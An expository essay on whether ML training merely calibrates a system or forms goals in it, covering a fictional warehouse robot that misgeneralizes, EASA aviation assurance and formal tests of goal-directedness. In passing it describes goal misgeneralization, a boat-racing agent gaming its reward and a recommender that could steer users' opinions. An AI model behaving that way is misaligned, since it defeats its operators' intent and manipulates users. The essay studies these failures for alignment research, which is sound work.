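# Training as calibration and training as goal formation: two views of what machine learning does to a system

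## Two descriptions of the same training process

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program without writing out its rules. Engineers start with a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They run it on examples, or let it act in an environment, score the result, and change the numbers to improve the score. After enough rounds, the function can sort photographs, translate Finnish or steer a vehicle. Engineers don't choose the final numbers one by one, and in a large system nobody can say in detail what most of them do.

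Training is commonly described in two ways. On the *calibration view*, people fix a system's purpose and training only improves how well the system serves it, much as a technician adjusts a kitchen scale until it reads one kilogram under a one-kilogram weight. On the *goal-formation view*, training produces aims in the system itself, and those aims may differ from the intended ones. Both sides accept the same equations and training records but disagree about what training has produced, and therefore about how to test the system, how to repair it and whom to blame when it fails.

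### How training changes a model

The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*, or weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks), explain them using a system that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The network gives each picture a score for every category. Before training, the right category is unlikely to get the highest score. An objective function measures the difference between the scores and the desired ones, and the machine changes its weights to reduce it. LeCun and colleagues liken the weights to "knobs" that together determine the output for each input.

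The *training objective* is the measure that guides changes to the parameters. It can be a loss, which the procedure pushes down, or a reward, which it pushes up. To reduce a loss, the procedure computes its gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

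A toy model has a single parameter *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², which is lowest when *w* is 3. If *w* starts at 5, the loss is 4 and its slope is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, and the loss falls to 2.56. The next step brings *w* to 4.28 and the loss to about 1.64. A real network has vastly more parameters and a far more irregular loss, but training it repeats the same step many times.

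The rule does not include the engineers' intentions, which can affect the outcome only through the loss they wrote, the data they gathered and the way they designed and set up the network. *Machine learning (ML)*, an explainer from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes the result in suitably modest terms: the calculations optimize the parameters so that the model's behaviour reflects the data or experience.

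Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through this process in stages, starting with *pretraining*. As Melanie Mitchell describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing. It assigns a probability to each candidate for that word, and the gradient step raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

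*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as a collection of radiology images or of well-written answers to customers. It uses the same arithmetic as the earlier training, but the examples are different and the model can already do a great deal when it starts.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical reward instead of being given the correct answer. The rule it uses to choose an action in each situation is its *policy*. Training changes the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations. The reward may come from people who rate a chatbot's replies, a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a sensor. Unlike a picture classifier, the system may receive a reward many steps after the action that led to it, and its own actions determine which situations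 it meets next.

### A robot that drives east

In an invented example, a company builds a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse and has to return to a charging dock when its battery runs low. The engineers use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that receives the camera image, a compass reading and the battery level, and outputs a direction and a speed. The robot earns one point when it reaches the dock and nothing otherwise. The dock happens to be at the east end of every training aisle.

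By the end of training the robot reaches the dock on practically every run. It weaves around pallets and brakes for people.

The policies "go to the dock" and "go east" take the robot to the same spot in the training aisles, so both earn one point per run. However long training continues in those aisles, the two policies will earn the same reward. Which one the engineers end up with depends on the network's starting parameters, its design, or perhaps how much easier it is to use a compass reading than to pick out a dock in a camera image.

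Then the company installs the robot in a new building, where the dock is at the west end. Engineers call this change a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. Following "go to the dock" would still earn one point per run, and following "go east" would earn none. The robot drives east. It skilfully goes around the pallets, brakes for a worker with a trolley, stops neatly at the east wall and stays there until its battery dies.

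People loosely call three different things the robot's objective. The *intended purpose* is what the company wants the robot to do, which is to keep itself charged. The company states this in documents outside the robot. The *training objective* is the one point given for each arrival. It belongs to the training software, and the finished robot may receive no reward at all in the new building. A *learned goal* is an outcome that a trained system steers towards across varied circumstances, whether or not anyone intended it. The two views disagree about whether the robot has a learned goal.

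On the calibration view, the company wanted a robot that reaches its dock, but it tuned the steering on too narrow a sample of aisles. Compass direction and dock position always agreed in that sample, so the tuning made the steering depend on the compass. The result is an instrument that is accurate in the range where the engineers adjusted it and wrong elsewhere, like a scale set at sea level and carried up a mountain. Someone who holds this view would not say that the robot wants to go east.

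On the goal-formation view, training produced a robot that steers for the east end, although the engineers wanted one that heads for docks. If a pallet blocks its way, it finds another route east, and if someone turns it around, it corrects its course. "Inaccurate" seems the wrong word for behaviour so well organized around an outcome that nobody at the company chose. Researchers have since produced real cases of this failure in simulated environments, so the example is plausible, though simplified.

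Everything the robot did in training fits both descriptions. The same difficulty arises with much more capable systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several rival predictions about what motivations training will give powerful AIs: a drive for reward itself, a collection of context-dependent habits, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that two AIs can behave almost identically in training and still produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations.

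### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over where the purpose lies. On the calibration view, it lies with people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), likewise defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives", and its introduction disclaims any intention to anthropomorphize. Yet within two pages of that definition, the same glossary describes an AI agent as something that acts "to achieve its goals" and defines autonomy as a system's capability to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without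 outside control.

On the goal-formation view, there is a second purpose inside the system. The main academic statement of this view is *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). Under its definition, a policy plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A robot that only keeps its compass needle on east would fail this test because it predicts nothing, even though it steers towards an outcome. Other researchers doubt that systems contain such goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a failed attempt to tell, from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks, which of two tasks each had learned, and concludes that networks do not encode goals directly.

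A second disagreement is about what an error is. Under the calibration view, an error is a gap between the output and the right output, so an engineer can measure hitting a rack and parking at the wrong wall on one scale. Ngo and colleagues treat these as different failures. A policy can act incompetently in new situations, or it can competently advance an unintended goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay instead attributes misalignment to the difficulty of specifying an objective completely. The system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command did not match what people meant. This account fits the warehouse robot awkwardly, because the robot was rewarded for reaching the dock, which is just what the company wanted. To apply it, one has to count the choice of training aisles as part of the specification, which is reasonable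 but stretches the word.

The views also lead to different expectations about how far a change will reach. Suppose the company fine-tunes the robot to dock faster. If training is calibration, docking should get faster and the robot's other behavior should stay roughly the same, apart from scattered side effects where settings share parameters. If training forms aims, the robot may have acquired something like a general preference for speed, and it may start cutting past workers in aisles that the fine-tuning never covered. Both views allow for side effects, but if training forms aims, those effects should look as if they serve a single end.

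To correct the robot, the engineers add aisles with docks at the west, north and south ends and train it again, as people on both sides would recommend. On the calibration view, the job is largely done once the robot passes tests over this wider range. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a hypothetical robot that is sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" and ignores traffic laws or attempts theft. It argues that people would immediately shut down and redesign such a robot, long before they trusted it with something important.

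On the goal-formation view, the engineers have ruled out one wrong goal and should ask which others remain. If a strip of yellow tape happens to lead to every dock in the enlarged training set, "follow the tape" earns full marks, just as "go east" did before. Making the robot better at its work doesn't necessarily help. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates how much reward the result would bring. If the reward estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions can make matters worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a warehouse robot with a better map may only reach the east wall sooner.

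Finally, the two views differ on how easily responsibility for the result can be traced. On the calibration view, it traces directly to the company, which set the purpose, tuned the instrument and used it in a building unlike the ones it had tuned it for. On the goal-formation view, responsibility is harder to trace because nobody chose the goal "go east", and an engineer could have read every line of the reward code without finding it. But people did choose the aisles and decide to deploy the system, so the fact that nobody chose the goal does not by itself excuse anyone. Legal responsibility is a separate question.

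Some writers apply one view to every case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that the human role in making modern AI is "that of natural selection" rather than that of an engineer. They also think that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into complications, even a method with no close biological counterpart.

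Most positions are less sweeping, and nobody has to apply the same view to every system. It would be odd to say that a network that sorts pictures of pets has aims, and neither view requires it. A person can also apply different views to different stages of training, treating pretraining as fitting a model to text while suspecting that long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks produces a system that pursues goals. Both camps already accept some of this. Ngo and colleagues take no firm stance on how far existing networks have goals of the kind they define, and argue only that such goals will become much more extensive over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long time horizon as notorious for misalignment. Its example is a boat-racing agent that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead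 of finishing the race, though the essay predicts that agents built this way will be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. The useful question is therefore which systems, and which stages of their training, each description fits.

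## What engineers mean by calibration, and how far trained networks fit it

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), the field's standard glossary, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines it as a two-step operation that leaves the instrument unchanged. A technician first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to values known from measurement standards, including the uncertainty in both, and then uses that relation to convert a reading into a measurement result.

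Changing an instrument so that it gives prescribed readings for given values of the quantity is a separate operation, which JCGM calls *adjustment of a measuring system*. According to the notes to this entry, adjustment should not be confused with calibration. Calibration has to come before adjustment, and the technician must usually calibrate again afterwards. By these definitions, the technician with the kitchen scale is adjusting it.

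Training also resembles adjustment, because it alters the network until it gives prescribed outputs for given inputs. Calibration in the VIM's sense is closer to what engineers do after training, when they run the network on new examples with known answers and record how far off its outputs are.

Beamex, a supplier of calibration equipment, notes in its glossary that many instrument manufacturers wrongly say "calibration" when they mean alignment or adjustment. The distinction will probably survive the next revision of the standard vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July, keeps separate entries for calibration and adjustment and puts them in different chapters.

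Car makers use the word in a sense closer to the calibration view. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines calibration data as values that engineers apply to software parameters after building the software. Examples include an engine's idle speed and a table that sets ignition timing for each speed and load. Calibration data contain no executable code. Under the standard, engineers should specify each value's purpose, valid range and units, and any known dependencies between values. If the engine idles too fast, an engineer can look up the number responsible and correct it.

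Taken literally, that definition covers the weights of a neural network, which are numbers that engineers load into a finished program. But a network's program contains little more than multiplication and addition, whereas an engine controller's program already contains the logic of running an engine. Suppose a single neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, to a number called a bias, and fires if the total is above zero. With a bias of −0.5, it fires when at least one input is 1. With a bias of −1.5, it fires only when both are. Changing the bias turns "or" into "and", which in ordinary software would take an edit to the code. A car's calibration data can also switch functions on and off, but engineers wrote and tested each of those functions beforehand.

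Machine-learning researchers use "calibrated" in a different sense. They call a classifier calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 pictures it labels "cat, 90%" show cats. Engineers can often fix an overconfident classifier by dividing its raw scores by a single number, which lowers its stated confidence without changing its top answer. Good calibration doesn't make a system good at its job. For example, a forecaster who gives the town's long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but no help to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

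### A sensor and a neuron that agree

A temperature sensor reads 2 in ice water, at 0 degrees, and 98 in boiling water, at 100 degrees. If its response is a straight line, 96 units of reading correspond to 100 degrees, so

true value = (reading − 2) × 100/96

and a reading of 26 means 24 × 100/96 = 25 degrees. A technician who leaves the sensor alone and applies this formula to its readings has calibrated it. One who alters the electronics so that the display shows 0 and 100 has adjusted it.

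A single linear neuron can learn the same correction. It multiplies the reading by a weight *w* and adds a bias *b*. To keep the arithmetic stable, an engineer first divides all readings and temperatures by 100. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at the two known points:

loss = (0.02*w* + *b*)² + (0.98*w* + *b* − 1)²

Suppose both parameters start at zero, where the loss is 1. Its slope is −1.96 for *w* and −2 for *b*, so a step of size 0.1 moves them to 0.196 and 0.2, and the loss falls to about 0.41. After a hundred steps both are within a thousandth of their final values, *w* = 1.0417 and *b* = −0.0208. In degrees, that is a gain of 100/96 and an offset of −2.08, the same as in the technician's formula, and no one would say that the neuron had acquired a goal by reaching them.

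Calibration is a good description here because four conditions hold together. The designer fixed the function in advance as a straight line from reading to temperature, and no choice of *w* and *b* will make the neuron measure humidity. The reference standard is external, since ice water is at 0 degrees whatever the sensor shows. There are only two parameters, and their roles are so well known that the VIM lists offset adjustment and gain adjustment by name. The effect of changing either parameter is predictable over the whole range, so raising *b* by 0.01 raises every result by one degree.

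Adding a third parameter to the neuron is enough to upset this. In the original units, the new parameter, *c*, multiplies (reading − 2) × (reading − 98). This term is zero at both reference points, so the fit there is perfect whatever the value of *c*. The slope of the loss with respect to *c* is also zero, so training leaves *c* at its starting value. If that value is 0.01, a reading of 26 now gives 25 − 17.28, or about 7.7 degrees, which is about 17 degrees too low. The warehouse robot had the same problem, because "go to the dock" and "go east" fit its training aisles equally well.

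### Where a large network departs from the sensor

Choosing the design of a large network fixes much less than choosing a straight line does. The design sets the form of the inputs and outputs but leaves open a very large range of functions between them. Engineers rely on this when they take a network trained for one task and fine-tune it for another, keeping much the same structure. People do specify the function they want in advance, but they do so in a document, and the network's structure doesn't enforce it.

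Only some networks have an external reference standard. Whether a photograph shows a runway sign, for example, doesn't depend on the network. Even so, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, warns in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning that annotators can make mistakes in labels, and that cameras or a single source of data can also introduce errors. For a chatbot, the reference is often the opinion of human raters, who disagree with one another. The warehouse robot had a good reference, because it earned its point only when it reached the dock, but it didn't have reference points in enough places.

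Hardly any parameters in a large network have known roles. A large language model has billions of parameters, and EASA lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges of the technology. The early layers of an image network are one partial exception. As EASA notes, they learn to detect edges and colours, which is why engineers often freeze them when they retrain the rest. But knowing what a layer does is much less precise than knowing the valid range of one number, as an engineer does for idle speed.

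A large network is also harder to predict. The gradient predicts how a small change in a weight will affect the loss on the training examples, but not on other inputs. The two-parameter neuron ends up with the same values from any starting point, but a large network may not, so EASA wants applicants to examine what happens when they replace some of the data, add noise or start from different random parameters. Applicants have to measure these effects, whereas the sensor technician could calculate them on paper.

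A network can differ from the sensor in all these ways without having any aims. It may simply be a complicated instrument that nobody fully understands. But calling training "just calibration" doesn't justify trusting a network as much as people rightly trust a temperature sensor calibrated at two points.

### Why traceability fails for learned functions

Aviation engineers ran into this problem in practice, because regulators have to approve software before it flies. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, depends on traceability. Engineers break the system's requirements down into detailed ones, write code to satisfy them and record which code serves which requirement. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to its code, or a line of code back to its requirement. Code with no requirement behind it may do something nobody asked for, and the reviewer can find such code by reading.

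Suppose a company builds a network that recognizes runway signs from a cockpit camera, and one requirement is to recognize a certain sign from 50 metres in the rain. The company can trace this requirement to rainy training pictures and to tests, but not to the code, because the same loop of multiplications handles every sign in all weather and no weight is specific to rain. DO-178C also requires engineers to check that their tests exercise all the code. A single picture makes nearly all of a network's code run, so this check passes almost at once and means very little.

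*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares aviation certification with AI governance. It takes its diagnosis from CoDANN II, a report from an EASA research project: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper counts the training process and the weights as the real source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. This is nearly the opposite of ISO 26262, under which parameter values are by definition not code. For learned functions, the paper's view is more accurate, as the change from "or" to "and" suggests.

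The paper also objects that many models pick their outputs partly at random, so identical inputs can produce different results. This is true of chatbots, but randomness isn't the underlying problem. A sign recognizer with frozen weights and predictable hardware can give the same output for the same picture every time, yet its weights are just as hard to trace.

The conventional approach does work in some cases. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as runway-sign classification. The standard methods are insufficient for levels A and B.

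### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's response is "learning assurance", planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". A DO-178C reviewer, by contrast, looks for errors in code. Under learning assurance, the trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle situations it hasn't encountered before and withstand disturbances.

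Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, with design down the left side and verification up the right. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W. The process still begins at the top left, with requirements. For the sign recognizer, the company writes down what the component must do, how reliably, and under what conditions. These conditions are the operational design domain, a list of parameters with ranges, such as distance, brightness, weather and camera blur. The company also sets quality requirements for the data, and experts review the whole list.

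The next step is data management, in which the company collects, labels and cleans pictures, then divides them into training, validation and independent test sets. It has to show that the data are complete and representative. One method is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the pictures in every combination. Five distances, four light levels and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, and any combination without pictures, such as one with fog at dusk, is a gap in the data. EASA concedes that experts have to judge completeness case by case and that no one can codify every possible background in an image.

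The same grid would have exposed the warehouse robot's fault if the engineers had listed the dock's direction as a parameter, because every box except "east" would have been empty. If yellow tape had led to every dock, the grid would probably have missed that, because few people would think to list tape.

Before training starts, the company chooses the network's structure, the learning algorithm, the loss and the way to set the starting parameters. It must confirm that the system won't go on learning in service, which EASA doesn't accept at this stage. It must also provide a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on the gap *G* between the error seen in development and the error to expect in operation. A classic bound that EASA cites holds with probability 1 − δ:

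*G* < √[(*d* × log(2*N*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *N*]

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. With a million examples, δ at 5% and a simple family with *d* = 3, the gap is below 0.7 percentage points. If *d* is also a million, which is modest for a large network, the limit on the gap is 83 percentage points, and the company learns almost nothing from it. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

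As a fallback, EASA allows bounds that come from testing and don't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test pictures, a standard statistical inequality puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, however large the network. This requires a large extra data set, and the guarantee no longer holds if the pictures in flight are of a different kind from those in the test.

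The company then trains the network, checks it on the validation set and repeats the process until it performs well enough. Afterwards it verifies the result on the test set. It tries small disturbances such as sensor noise, harsh conditions such as snow and fog, pictures from outside the design domain, and adversarial inputs constructed to cause errors. If the results are poor and the team changes the data or the settings, it may have to build a new test set, since it has used the old one to guide the design. This resembles the VIM's rule about calibrating again after an adjustment.

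That completes the first V. In the second, engineers turn the trained model into something that can run on an aircraft. They freeze the network, so that its weights become constants, and convert it for the target hardware. Conventional software assurance now works again, because the description of the frozen model serves as a specification. Engineers can prove that the code on board implements it faithfully, including the value of each weight, even though nobody can say why a given weight has that value. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, explains the second V in these terms and treats compliance with DO-178C as a key consideration for its own compiler.

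Engineers now rerun the test set on the converted model, account for any differences from the original, and test the component together with the real sensors. In a further step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", they check whether the test set covered the whole design domain and whether the evaluation covered every pair of the domain's parameters. The process ends at the top right of the W, where the company returns to conventional methods and verifies the complete component against the requirements it wrote at the start.

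Under this process, EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, only for components below the two highest levels of criticality in aircraft software. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses data without those answers, only for low-criticality components. The March 2024 paper leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

### The standard and the rules in late 2026

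A joint working group of EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International is drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, meant to give companies an accepted way to meet the rules. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. The draft's title then described it as a process standard for products "implementing AI". Its current title is narrower and refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the document as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The group plans a supporting document, a set of use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

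EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal, detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would carry the general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) described its work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

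The concept paper has progressed faster. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons over explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. For now, companies have guidance and proposals but no finished standard.

### A fixed function without known settings

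EASA's process fits one half of the calibration view, because people state what the component is for before training begins and check the finished component against that statement. Nothing the network learns can change the statement, and EASA does not accept online learning, which keeps the weights from changing after approval. In its September account, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what task a system is meant to support and what it should not be used for. This is an engineering question, although "intended purpose" also has a legal definition in the AI Act.

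The other half of calibration, in which parameters are settings with known roles, largely doesn't apply to trained networks. In its September account, EASA accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system will behave, and that its behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". The applicant's evidence therefore concerns the data, the process and the measured results. If a sign recognizer misreads signs in fog, the company collects more pictures of signs in fog and retrains it rather than looking for a faulty weight.

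According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed third issue, EASA calls the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. An applicant who can't show which rule produced an output shows instead that the output arose under declared conditions. This substitute is reasonable, but only as good as the list of conditions. When a company takes a model approved for one airport to another, it must revisit the ranges in its design domain, but EASA's starting assumption is that it will need no new parameters. The warehouse company could have made the same assumption about its new building and been wrong, because it needed to add the direction of the dock as a parameter.

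None of this requires EASA to accept the goal-formation view. Its guidance is meant to prevent "unintended behaviour", which includes a robot driving to the wrong wall, whether or not the robot has a goal. Someone who believes that training forms goals could also follow the W-shaped process, but would then search for other goals that fit the same data.

Aviation's experience also gives lopsided evidence about the two views. The main success that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* names is sign recognition, where there is no reason to suspect the network of having an aim. The guidance for systems that learn by reward, where that suspicion is strongest, is still in draft.

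## What it means for a trained system to have a goal

Deciding whether a system trained by reward has a goal requires a standard for what counts as having one, and people use the word "goal" for at least four different things.

The intended purpose and the training objective both lie outside the trained system. The *best-fitting objective* is whichever aim lets an observer predict the system's behaviour most accurately. A *represented goal* is something inside the system that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to choose its actions.

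The warehouse robot could have a different goal in each of these senses. The company wants it to stay charged. The training software gave it a point for reaching the dock, and would have done so even if the dock had no power. Someone watching it in the new building predicts it best by assuming that it heads for the east wall. Suppose that engineers find a component in the network that predicts how much further east each possible move will take the robot, and that the robot always makes the move with the highest prediction. Its represented goal is then eastward distance, not the east wall. The observer and the engineers will make the same predictions until someone leaves a loading door open in the east wall and the robot drives out into the yard, as only the engineers would expect. The engineers might instead find only a rule that keeps the compass needle on east, and then the robot has no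 represented goal.

Writers often merge some of these senses. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge treats the objective people put into a machine as specified by its loss function, but grants that data and network design can also cause misalignment. Boge's example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows why it helps to keep the senses apart. The program's loss mainly measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions. Biologists also wanted to understand how proteins fold, which no part of the loss rewards. Yet a later experiment suggests that the network learned something like the energy function that governs folding. An energy function isn't a goal, but the example shows that a network can learn something its loss doesn't specify.

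### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help us predict. He calls this the intentional stance. He distinguishes it from the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will work as its makers meant it to.

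The calibration view comes closest to the design stance, which wrongly predicts that the warehouse robot will go to the dock in its new building, because its makers meant it to. The physical stance would give the right prediction, but only by working through every multiplication in the network. The description "it heads east" gives the same prediction without that calculation.

Dennett's standard is easy to meet. He describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. A chess program easily meets the standard, since the best way to guess its next move is to look for a strong one. So does a language-model agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser. If a user asks it for the cheapest flight, we can expect it to compare prices. But the standard doesn't specify how much better goal-based predictions have to be than other predictions.

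Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device", in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes. They average over many candidate devices and many candidate agents, work out how probable each group makes the observed behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

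P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate devices chose each move from the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The candidate agents headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it hugged the walls, a rule for turning at walls explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding them, even though it appeared to have that goal.

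Orseau and colleagues tested a trajectory that went most of the way to one balloon and then turned towards another. Their method strongly favoured "agent" over "device" as the explanation if the candidate agents could change goals along the way, but favoured "device" if they couldn't. They call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on which explanations the observer considers.

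They place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The warehouse robot may be close to the edge too, since "keep the needle on east and go round obstacles" is also short. The answer is clearer for game-playing programs. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, can choose moves by reacting to the board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. The same would hold for a chess network of this kind. A language-model agent is harder to judge, because nobody can list all the goals and rules it might be following. "It continues text much as its training data would" is also a short description, and it includes no goal.

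### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They take a candidate goal and construct a range of imaginary agents that pursue it, from hopeless to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its level of success permits. Then they find the agent that best predicts the real system's behaviour and compare its predictions with random guessing.

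In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-matching pursuer also does so 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this pursuer gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

score = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour isn't random either.

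A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one gets the maximum score for a choice between two actions, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 per decision. A perfect score is therefore no sign of sophistication. The maximum rises with the number of options, so a chess program with thirty legal moves can score up to ln 30, or about 3.4 per move. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it than reaching a hard one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a grid, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell, because more policies could do well without aiming at it.

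The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. If the outcomes are the policy's own actions, a policy that never acts at random always gets the maximum score, because some goal fits those actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little value in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. For a language-model agent, the observer would have to measure effects outside the text, such as whether a flight gets booked.

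In the training aisles, the warehouse robot would score the same for "reach the dock" as for "reach the east end", and only the new building distinguishes the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that, after a distribution shift, true goals would still predict behaviour well, while spurious ones would not.

### Would the system have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. It argues that a method like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually does, may wrongly classify a rock as an agent because it happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. The rock does not meet the causal definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

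They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. It would also start going left if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the side it didn't choose. A system that changes its policy in both cases is steering towards the cheese.

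An installed thermostat fails the test for agency because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning. They argue that a policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is.

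This partly supports the calibration view, because it attributes much of the purposefulness to the process that made the system. But the training process adapts to the reward, not to the company's wishes. If the engineers had mistakenly given the point for reaching the west wall, training would have produced a robot that went there.

Some chess programs can pass Kenton's test without retraining, and others can't. If bishops could move no more than three squares, a program that searches ahead using the rules it is given would choose different moves as soon as someone entered the new rule. A frozen network that picks moves straight from the board would need retraining. Language-model agents also have frozen weights, but they can respond to a written description of a change. If a user writes that the delete button now archives files, a capable agent will use the button differently, so it can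 pass the test without retraining, at least for changes that someone tells it about.

The test can also reveal goals that a design seems to exclude. Some researchers had proposed training a recommender system on the clicks predicted by a model of its users, so that it would gain nothing by shifting their opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past users' behaviour. If people's opinions had reacted differently to what they saw, the model would have been different and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the recommender can therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the outcome that matters, the test identifies one of that outcome's causes as the goal.

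### Goals inside the network

Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, a policy has goals only if it chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, the effects of each action, and reward. At every step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the total reward. If its reward model robustly represents outcomes in the world, those outcomes are its goals.

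Under a definition of having a goal that requires prediction, a thermostat has no goal because it predicts nothing, but a chess program that searches ahead does have one. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, learned concepts such as king safety. The hand-written evaluation of a leading chess engine also includes king safety, but programmers wrote that engine's goal themselves, so the engine represents the goal without having learned it.

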